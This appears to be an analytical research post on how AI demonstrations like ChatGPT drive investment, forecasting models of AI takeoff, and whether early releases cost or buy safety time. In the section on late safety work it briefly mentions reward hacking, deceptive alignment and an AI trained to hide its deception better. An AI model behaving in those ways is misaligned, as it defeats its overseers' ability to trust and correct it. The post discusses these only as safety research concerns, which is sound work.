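Events since 2022 suggest the threshold was far too high for a first wake-up. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, equates automating 6% of cognitive tasks with about $3 trillion a year in economic value. AI was then adding less than $100 billion a year, which suggested it could not readily automate even 1% of tasks. Yet the surge in data-center spending had begun by 2024. In late 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was still about $20 billion a year, according to the AI Futures Project, or less than 1% of $3 trillion. Revenue understates what AI could do if companies reorganized their work around it, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

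In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called Davidson's guess that wake-up would come in about 2034 "way too conservative". But Alexander was not sure that wake-up had already happened, since Davidson had compared it to a country preparing for war. The model uses a single date for convenience, but the real process is more gradual. Investors may have woken up after ChatGPT while most governments had not.

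Davidson wrote that wake-up will probably come long before AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, once "impressive demos" reveal how much work AI could take over. He warned in a footnote that larger training runs now "might cause 'wake up' and thus bring AI timelines forward by many years". But his model has no term for this indirect downside of scaling early. In the model, wake-up depends on what AI can do, whether or not anyone has seen it. A secret AI system that could automate 6% of tasks would therefore set off the boom. The release of ChatGPT would have no effect, because it gave the public an easier way to use abilities that OpenAI already had.

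The date of wake-up can also move for reasons that no investor would notice. The model's code calculates the effective compute needed to automate a few percent of tasks from the amounts needed for 20% and 100%, so raising the requirement for 100% lowers the requirement for the first few percent. If a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more effective compute than Davidson thought, and leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, the requirement for 5% falls to about a twelfth of what it was. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, even though full automation has become harder.

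### Investment chosen by a planner

Davidson's model doesn't include investment motivated by expected profit. Epoch AI tried to explain investment with the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), which combines a compute-centric model with a model of the whole economy. In the model, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks. This raises economic output, and part of the increase is invested in AI. Investment also rises because more capable AI offers a better return.

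A single imaginary planner divides output among consumption, AI and other capital to maximize the discounted value of people's consumption over time. Adjustment costs make fast construction more expensive than slow construction, so spending everything on chips immediately is a bad plan. If the extra cost is the square of the number of data centers built each year, building four in one year adds 16 units of cost, while building two a year for two years adds eight. Adjustment costs therefore spread investment out, much as shortages of memory and power do in reality.

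In the basic version of GATE, the planner has perfect foresight, so no demonstration can surprise it. It knows from the start how much effective compute each task requires, and it invests in 2025 knowing what AI will do in 2035. AI's success leads to more investment in the model, but through real growth in output and returns that the planner foresaw. After ChatGPT, investors invested more because their expectations had changed, long before AI had made the economy much larger.

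An optional add-on makes the planner uncertain about how much computing it takes to automate a given share of tasks. The planner starts with a range of beliefs and revises them as results come in. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce investment, so good news could increase it. This is the closest any of these models comes to a demonstration effect. But the planner both builds the AI and pays for it, so it learns of every result immediately. Keeping an AI system private for a year would make no difference, because no investor would learn anything new from its release.

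GATE has no rival firms either. Epoch AI used a single planner to avoid making arbitrary choices about how AI companies compete, and left other market structures for later work. GATE therefore doesn't represent companies releasing models early for fear of being second, hiring away competitors' staff, or repeating research that another company has kept secret.

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub admired GATE but saw its lack of a market as a limitation. Golub noted that a planner's choices would match those of a competitive market under ideal conditions, apart from the effects of research on people who don't pay for it. Golub recommended adding "wedges", which are effective taxes or subsidies that push investment away from what the planner would choose. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, for example, firms may overinvest to secure a monopoly, as if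 they were subsidized. Golub thought wedges could have large effects on timelines.

GATE users could represent demonstrations with wedges, which act like taxes or subsidies on investment. Investors who doubt that AI will work behave as if their returns were taxed, and a convincing demonstration acts as a tax cut. If it also starts a race, it adds a subsidy. GATE already has an add-on in which users choose wedges to represent underinvestment in research. But to study ChatGPT, a user would have to guess how large the implicit tax was, how much ChatGPT cut it, and when somebody else would have cut it instead, and GATE would then calculate the consequences of those guesses.

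Epoch AI does not present GATE's results as its own forecasts, and recommends using the model more for broad patterns than for exact numbers. Estimating the months saved would require exact numbers.

### Why the missing part is hard to add

Forecasters can count chips and estimate the computing power behind a training run to within a factor of a few, but they have no comparable measure of what people believe about AI. Share prices reflect interest rates and other factors as well as beliefs about AI, and survey results depend on the question. The AI Futures Project ran into this problem when it checked *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario from April 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. The largest error was in a measure of public attention to AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen showed no increase, even though AI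 seemed to them much more prominent than a year before.

The scenario also had China's government bringing the country's AI projects together and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign that this had happened. They had predicted the technology better than they had predicted who would respond to it.

Competitors' responses are hard to predict partly because each response can prompt another. Suppose one company spends an extra $10 billion a year, and it and a rival each raise their spending by half of any increase by the other. The rival adds $5 billion, the first company adds another $2.5 billion, and so on, until together they are spending $20 billion more. If each matches 90% of the other's increases, the total is $100 billion. A forecaster who knew the size of the first increase exactly could therefore still be wrong about the total by a factor of five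 if they misjudged how strongly the companies respond to each other. A model that includes only total investment misses this, because the same total can come from one company's own plans or from several companies reacting to each other out of fear.

The delay between a demonstration and its effects also varies, from days for share prices to years for data centers. Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to look at the returns before funding the next step. Each new model would then be a demonstration to the investors deciding whether to fund its successor. Larger steps take longer to build, so a forecaster who relied on delays measured after ChatGPT would probably underestimate the delay after a 2027 release.

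Finally, only one investment surge on this scale has occurred. A model needs at least three numbers to explain it: how much ChatGPT changed beliefs, how strongly spending responds to beliefs, and how long the response takes. A large change in beliefs with a weak response fits the record as well as a small change with a strong one.

The computing power used in training runs has grown roughly steadily over the longer record, but this doesn't settle whether growth changed after ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* does not rule out an acceleration, and finds that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018. The estimated size of any change after ChatGPT therefore depends on which earlier years a forecaster uses for comparison.

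### Counting the surge twice

A spending trend that covers the years after ChatGPT's release already includes the extra spending that ChatGPT prompted. Adding a term for hype, to make up for a model's leaving out demonstrations, would count that spending twice.

Suppose that spending on AI would double every year without demonstrations but grows 2.5-fold a year with them. Chips and algorithms stay the same, and advanced AI requires a thousandfold rise in spending. A forecaster fits a trend to past spending and correctly finds 2.5-fold annual growth. That trend already includes the effect of demonstrations, but the forecaster counts it again by raising the growth factor by a quarter, which gives about 3.1-fold annual growth.

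| Assumed growth in spending per year | Years until advanced AI |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (no demonstrations) | 10.0 |
| 2.5-fold (the actual record) | 7.5 |
| 3.1-fold (demonstrations counted twice) | 6.1 |

In this example, demonstrations bring advanced AI forward by about two and a half years. Counting them twice makes the forecast almost a year and a half too early.

The opposite mistake happens when someone uses the model to estimate what one developer contributed. Suppose the developer does 5% of the world's research, and its releases are the only reason that spending grows 2.5-fold instead of twofold. If an analyst removes the developer's 5% but leaves the spending trend unchanged, the model shows a delay of about three weeks. This estimate counts only the loss of the developer's own research. Without its releases, spending would also have grown more slowly, so the true delay is about two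 and a half years.

When a model includes these effects only as part of a trend, it is hard to estimate how the forecast date would change if a developer behaved differently. The model may still be reasonable for predicting the date itself, because the past trend already reflects these effects if impressive releases keep coming and investors keep responding as before. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, extrapolates investment along with chip efficiency and algorithmic progress.

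Updating an older model can also introduce double counting. *Takeoff speeds update* reruns Davidson's model with newer data, in which effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. At 12-fold growth, the 500-billion-fold increase in the earlier illustration takes 11 years instead of 32. The newer data include models that developers trained after investors had begun to wake up. If the updated model still places a wake-up in the future, it may count part of the same response twice, once in the trend and again at the threshold. A second acceleration is possible, for instance if governments join in, but forecasting one would require separate evidence.

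Fitting a forecasting model only to data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would remove ChatGPT's effect, but not the effects of GPT-3 or earlier successes. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Some developers surely spent more because they had seen what others achieved, so no period in the data shows how spending would grow without demonstrations.

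### An illustrative extension

A small addition to a compute-centric model could separate what AI can do from what investors think it can do. The illustrative version below uses invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Let the gap be the number of years by which investors' beliefs lag behind the best existing AI. A gap of two years means that they think AI is only as capable as it really was two years ago. Spending then grows at the continuous rate

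growth(t) = g − k × gap(t − d)

Here g is how fast spending would grow if investors knew exactly what AI could do, k is how much each year of ignorance slows that growth, and d is the delay before a change in beliefs affects spending. The gap widens when developers make progress in private and shrinks when they demonstrate it. It can also become negative if investors are too optimistic, and a disappointing release then slows spending.

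Suppose that spending triples every year when the gap is zero and doubles when the gap is two years, so g is about 1.1 and k about 0.2. Investors are two years behind when a developer releases a product that closes the gap, and they keep up from then on. Without that release, a rival's product would have closed the gap somewhat later. Between the two dates, spending grows threefold a year instead of twofold, as in the example of a ChatGPT released three months late. If chips and algorithms stay the same, the formula for a level shift gives the time saved.

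| How much later the rival would have closed the gap | Lasting rise in spending | Weeks saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 11% | 4.8 |
| 1 year | 50% | 19 |
| 2 years | 125% | 39 |

The same release saves more than 20 times as much time when the closest rival is two years behind as when it is one month behind. Replaceability, meaning how soon someone else would have done the same thing, therefore matters most, but the fixed-input models can't represent it. The extension also distinguishes building a model from showing it, because a developer that trained the same model but kept it private wouldn't save that time.

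The delay d doesn't affect the time saved, because it postpones the response to either company's product by the same amount. The delay matters only if advanced AI arrives before the response does.

This version treats all investors alike and leaves out the effect of spending on AI progress. A fuller model would give each group its own gap and delay. Before GPT-3, for example, Google's engineers had a smaller gap than most investors, and a company with cash can act sooner than one that has to raise it.

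Fitting even the simple version would require several kinds of data. Researchers could measure the gap by surveying investors just before and just after each major release about what they think AI can do, then comparing the answers with test results. They would also need to know when each developer finished training its models, since private progress widens the gap. The same dates would show how soon a rival could have given a similar demonstration.

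Spending plans would be more useful than yearly totals for estimating k and d, because plans change before construction does. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta each report results every quarter, which gives 64 reports between ChatGPT's release and the end of October 2026. These reports are far from independent, since the four companies follow the same news and watch one another. But they cover many releases of different sizes, including disappointments such as Llama 4, so a model would have to explain the responses to those as well as the surge after ChatGPT.

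## What earlier attention and spending give back

Scaling early may do less indirect harm than the number of months lost would imply, because some early progress only replaces progress that would have come later and faster. Investors who spend their money now can't spend it again during takeoff, and governments that notice AI now have longer to prepare. But extra spending also pays for chip factories, which could make takeoff faster.

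### Christiano's offset

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that if developers had avoided RLHF, AI would have seemed less useful and people would have underestimated it for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people realized their mistake. He thought ChatGPT had a large impact because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. GPT-4 would probably have shown them if ChatGPT hadn't.

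He applied the same reasoning to money. If developers hold back, a later rush of spending starts from a lower level, so he would much rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If nobody can raise more than $100 billion for a single run, a developer spending $10 billion can increase its budget only tenfold, while one spending $1 billion can increase it a hundredfold. By Davidson's best guess, takeoff requires four tenfold increases in effective compute, and money alone could supply one of them in the first case and two in the second. Christiano concluded that such effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

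Six months later he estimated the size of the effect in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). The post is mainly about agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. He worried that if companies spent billions on larger models but only millions on agents, a small later investment in agents could suddenly make AI much more capable. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable.

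If an action gives back a fraction c of the time it takes away, it breaks even when a later day is worth 1/c earlier days. The break-even value is two earlier days at Christiano's best guess for c and 1.1 at the top of his range. If c is zero, the action can't break even, however valuable later days are. He thought a day with very powerful AI was probably worth two days in 2023, and in many cases much more.

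Christiano's estimate does not carry over to AI spending in general. He points out in a footnote that the average amount given back across all kinds of progress must be zero, because speeding up everything by a day makes advanced AI arrive a day sooner. Neglected areas give back some time, since investment in them could easily have grown later, while heavily funded areas give back a negative amount. He put software above zero and more or better computing hardware "well below 0". Much of the money that followed ChatGPT bought chips and data centers, so half a day is probably too high for the boom as a whole.

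There is little direct evidence that faster progress now means slower progress later. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI supported the idea. But a researcher who reviewed past advances in AI and other technologies found no sign that large advances changed the pace of later progress. The review was preliminary and used a small dataset without rigorous statistics.

Christiano also thought the effect of faster progress had changed over time. He believed the world would have been safer if a larger research community had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a larger number of worse computers, because further progress would have been expensive and easier to regulate. By 2023 he expected faster progress to do more harm than good, because people were working much harder to understand AI and adapt to it, so losing a month of that work mattered more.

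### How much is late safety work worth?

The offset matters only if time near the end is especially valuable. Christiano expected most effective safety work to come when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous. Such systems might show realistic forms of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted, or of deceptive alignment, in which it pretends to share their goals.

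Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, accepts that some safety work has to wait until advanced AI exists, but disputes that this is a reason to hurry toward it. He compares bringing it forward by several years to having every safety researcher hibernate for those years. Without the hurry, they could work on today's problems first and still study the dangerous systems when they arrived.

Researchers at the end would also be short of time, since a less careful developer might deploy its own AI if they waited. Hiring ten times as many people doesn't make conceptual work ten times faster. New ideas can take years to win broad acceptance, and complex safety tools take years to build and test. Researchers who see a failure won't necessarily know how to fix it. Byrnes warns that developers might train a deceptive AI to hide its deception better, or learn that their whole approach is wrong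 when it is too late to start again.

A possible reply is that safety researchers could not use the earlier years well. Much alignment work from before large language models rested on assumptions that those models later undermined, so an earlier GPT-3 might have saved researchers several wasted years. But an earlier GPT-3 helps only if it widens the gap between the first useful language models and advanced AI. If language models always lead to advanced AI about eight years later, getting them two years sooner gives researchers the same eight years to study them.

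Both sides are probably right about different kinds of work. Researchers can test a method for catching deception much better on an AI that deceives people, but they can't rush a new theory or a public consensus in the same way. Any single estimate of what a month of takeoff is worth has to average over these different kinds of work.

### Money spent and chips built

An early boom in AI spending leaves less room for a later one. As Christiano described in 2023, AI companies get an immediate boost if they buy every available chip. To get another boost, they need TSMC to make more chips, and after that they need somebody to build new factories. Each step takes longer, so a late jump in spending has less immediate effect.

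Much of this has since happened. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), chipmakers were producing nearly 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch their factories to AI chips. By spring 2026, demand exceeded supply. The article puts the growth in AI computing capacity since early 2022 at 1,000-fold, but its seven-month doubling time implies only about 170-fold. By either figure, developers have used up a lot of spare capacity. Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reported that leading developers feared they had bought too little computing power.

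Investors could still pay for a large expansion. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that chip factories cost little compared with what customers already spend on AI hardware, and that Nvidia could afford to subsidize new ones. Epoch AI's estimates of waiting times suggest that this money would take years to produce chips, so it could cause a surge, but hardly an overnight one.

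The same spending also leaves more hardware in the world. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* objected that more plentiful chips would enlarge the compute overhang he had warned about a year earlier. It doubted that he would raise the money, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double yearly spending on chipmaking equipment.

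Altman told critics that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks predicting failure, according to Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*. His reply doesn't resolve the contradiction. Some defenders of the plan gave a better answer, arguing that new chips would go straight into AI data centers, so developers would learn about problems gradually as they scaled up. They thought the danger was a world full of idle chips that someone suddenly learned to use.

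Chips already in use for other work can create an overhang too. If frontier research uses a quarter of the world's AI computing power, developers could in principle quadruple the computing power used for research by reassigning chips that serve customers and run advertising. A boom reduces this risk if it raises frontier research's share. If the share stays the same, a fourfold jump is still possible, but from a larger base.

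An earlier takeoff also starts with less advanced algorithms. Suppose induced spending doubles the world's computing power from now on, and computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, so takeoff starts ln(2) / ln(9) years, or 3.8 months, sooner. Effective compute is the same as it would have been at the later start, but the world has about 1.4 times as much computing power and its algorithms are about 0.7 times as efficient. Takeoff therefore begins with less room to increase spending and more room to improve algorithms.

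That exchange is dangerous if AI can improve algorithms faster than people can build data centers. It would matter less if computing power were already plentiful. Byrnes thinks existing hardware is enough for a fast takeoff once somebody knows how to build AGI. If he is right, neither using up spare chips nor building more would change much.

### Can early investment make takeoff faster?

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) tries to work out which effect is larger. Its author had expected early investment to soften takeoff but came to the opposite conclusion. The model adds up three sources of progress:

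capability = log(investment) + log(computing per dollar) + log(software efficiency)

Each source of capability growth has limited room left to grow, and takeoff starts when capability reaches 36, which corresponds to 10³⁶ operations. Because this threshold is fixed, developers who reach it by spending more have made less progress on hardware and software, so they start takeoff with more improvements still to find.

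AI then helps to find further improvements. Software improves fastest because it doesn't require building a factory first. A developer can also run many copies of its AI as researchers on the computer that trained it. In the model, 100 times more investment allows ten times as many copies, and 100 times as many copies do ten times as much research, so research output grows with the fourth root of investment.

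The author then assumed that developers used up their room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff. The top speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the effect of the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with it. The author chose several of the parameters arbitrarily and warned readers to pay more attention to the relative change than to the speeds themselves.

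The result applies only when timelines are short. If advanced AI is far enough away, spending will reach its limit before takeoff whether or not the boom starts early. Early investment then doesn't change the speed of takeoff, and it gives researchers longer to study capable models.

Even with short timelines, the model does not imply that a single release would have a large effect. Research output grows with the fourth root of investment, so doubling output takes 16 times the investment. The 5% increase in investment that Christiano was willing to attribute to ChatGPT would raise output by about 1%. Even if ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused the whole 2.4-fold surge in investment in 2023, it would raise output by only about 24%. The jump from 24 to 52 depends on a far larger change in spending.

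The model also measures the top speed of takeoff after AI has automated more than 90% of cognitive work, not how long takeoff lasts overall. The author acknowledges that early investment may give researchers more time with AI close to human level. Takeoff could therefore start sooner and last longer, yet still end in a faster burst. The extra months would help people prepare for that burst but wouldn't give them more time during it.

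One commenter objected that the model keeps the room for extra spending constant, when it doubles every couple of years as companies produce more AI chips, and that rapid early spending would leave less time for it to grow. The objection is right about spending on existing chips, but spending on new factories makes the room grow faster.

Whether early investment backfires depends largely on how quickly AI can improve software. The post's author raised investment in Davidson's takeoff model and found a change in the same direction, but didn't consider this enough to confirm the result. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that software progress might become ten times faster once AI can do all AI research, unless bottlenecks such as diminishing returns prevent it. If they do, the remaining room for better algorithms is less dangerous, and early investment is less likely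 to backfire. The author spent 33 hours on the post and said it might be wrong in important ways, so it is better evidence that early investment could backfire than that it is likely to.

### Attention from governments

Early releases draw attention from lawmakers as well as investors. In the exchange about Anthropic, Karnofsky argued that releasing ChatGPT later would also have delayed attention from policymakers. He thought the earlier attention might offset much of the downside of an early release for anyone who hoped that regulation would slow AI, because the time since the excitement began may matter more for governments than for researchers.

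Another participant in the debate about OpenAI's releases replied that a good result of a release is not necessarily a benefit of making it early. Without GPT-4, some other system would eventually have alarmed the public, perhaps at the same level of capability. People would have had just as much warning relative to the danger, and companies would have raced less in the meantime.

ChatGPT's actual release brought advanced AI forward by at most 4.8 weeks compared with a release three months later. If governments need a fixed time to act after the public first gets excited about AI, the earlier release also brought new rules forward by 13 weeks, so they would be in place about eight weeks longer before advanced AI arrived. If governments respond to capability instead, GPT-4 would have prompted the same rules on the same date, and the earlier release could only have reduced the time between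 the rules and advanced AI.

The first view has some support. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 came out within four months, which may have alarmed people who would have ignored slower progress. The United Kingdom held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The write-up of the backfire model described both as surprising progress.

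Some of that progress didn't last. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. Other measures survived. The European Union has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document them since August 2025, and to assess serious risks from the most powerful ones. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The UK institute that tested Mythos also grew out of the government's 2023 response.

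These measures mostly help governments find out what developers are doing. They may make the months of takeoff more useful, but they don't lengthen it much. Amodei and the New York lawmakers were still calling for a slower pace in autumn 2026, after AI systems had broken into real companies. That timing fits the view that governments respond to capability.

Karnofsky himself was unimpressed by what the attention had achieved. By July 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, he believed humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, though he still put the chance of a good outcome at roughly even.

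Developers may be able to inform governments without a popular product. Christiano's wild guess was that publishing information about what AI can do has benefits five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. He reasoned that people outside the field learn the most from such information, while those pushing AI forward already know much of it. This supports publishing test results more than releasing the model early, since a release also brings in customers and revenue.

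### A break-even ledger

Suppose an early release makes takeoff start six months sooner and last two months longer, so that it ends four months sooner. The release breaks even only if a month during takeoff is worth 6 / 2 = 3 months before takeoff.

If two of the six months are lost directly and four indirectly, and the indirect loss turns out to be twice as large, at eight months, the total loss rises to ten months. A month during takeoff must then be worth five earlier ones. The table adds two cases in which the extra spending also changes the length of takeoff.

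| Case | Direct cost in months | Indirect cost in months | Months added to takeoff | Break-even value of a takeoff month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Indirect cost doubles | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Indirect cost doubles, and new chip factories shorten takeoff by a month | 2 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Indirect cost doubles, and so do the months added | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |

Analysts who agree that the indirect loss is eight months could still disagree by a factor of four about the break-even value of a takeoff month. Those who expect the money to use up existing chips, and so prevent a later rush, will favor the last row, while those who expect it mainly to pay for new factories will favor the third. If those factories shortened takeoff by two months or more, the release would add no time to takeoff, and no value of a takeoff month could justify it.

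Government attention can affect the calculation in two ways. If it leads to rules that slow takeoff by one more month, the break-even value in the second row falls from 5 to about 3.3. Rules that only require disclosure leave the break-even value unchanged but may raise the actual value of a takeoff month, since researchers and officials would know more about the systems.

A month during takeoff could easily be worth more or less than three earlier months. Suppose half of useful safety work is experimental and five times as productive during takeoff, while the other half is conceptual and only half as productive under time pressure. A month during takeoff is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 earlier months. The early release is a slight net loss on the original estimate and a clear net loss if the indirect cost doubles.

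If a decision brings advanced AI forward by years, no plausible value for an extra month of takeoff would make up for the lost time. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerators* argues that scaling up the GPT models and founding Anthropic each shortened timelines so much that nothing else could compensate. If one of those decisions brought advanced AI forward by three years and lengthened takeoff by two months, each added month of takeoff would have to be worth 18 of the earlier months lost.
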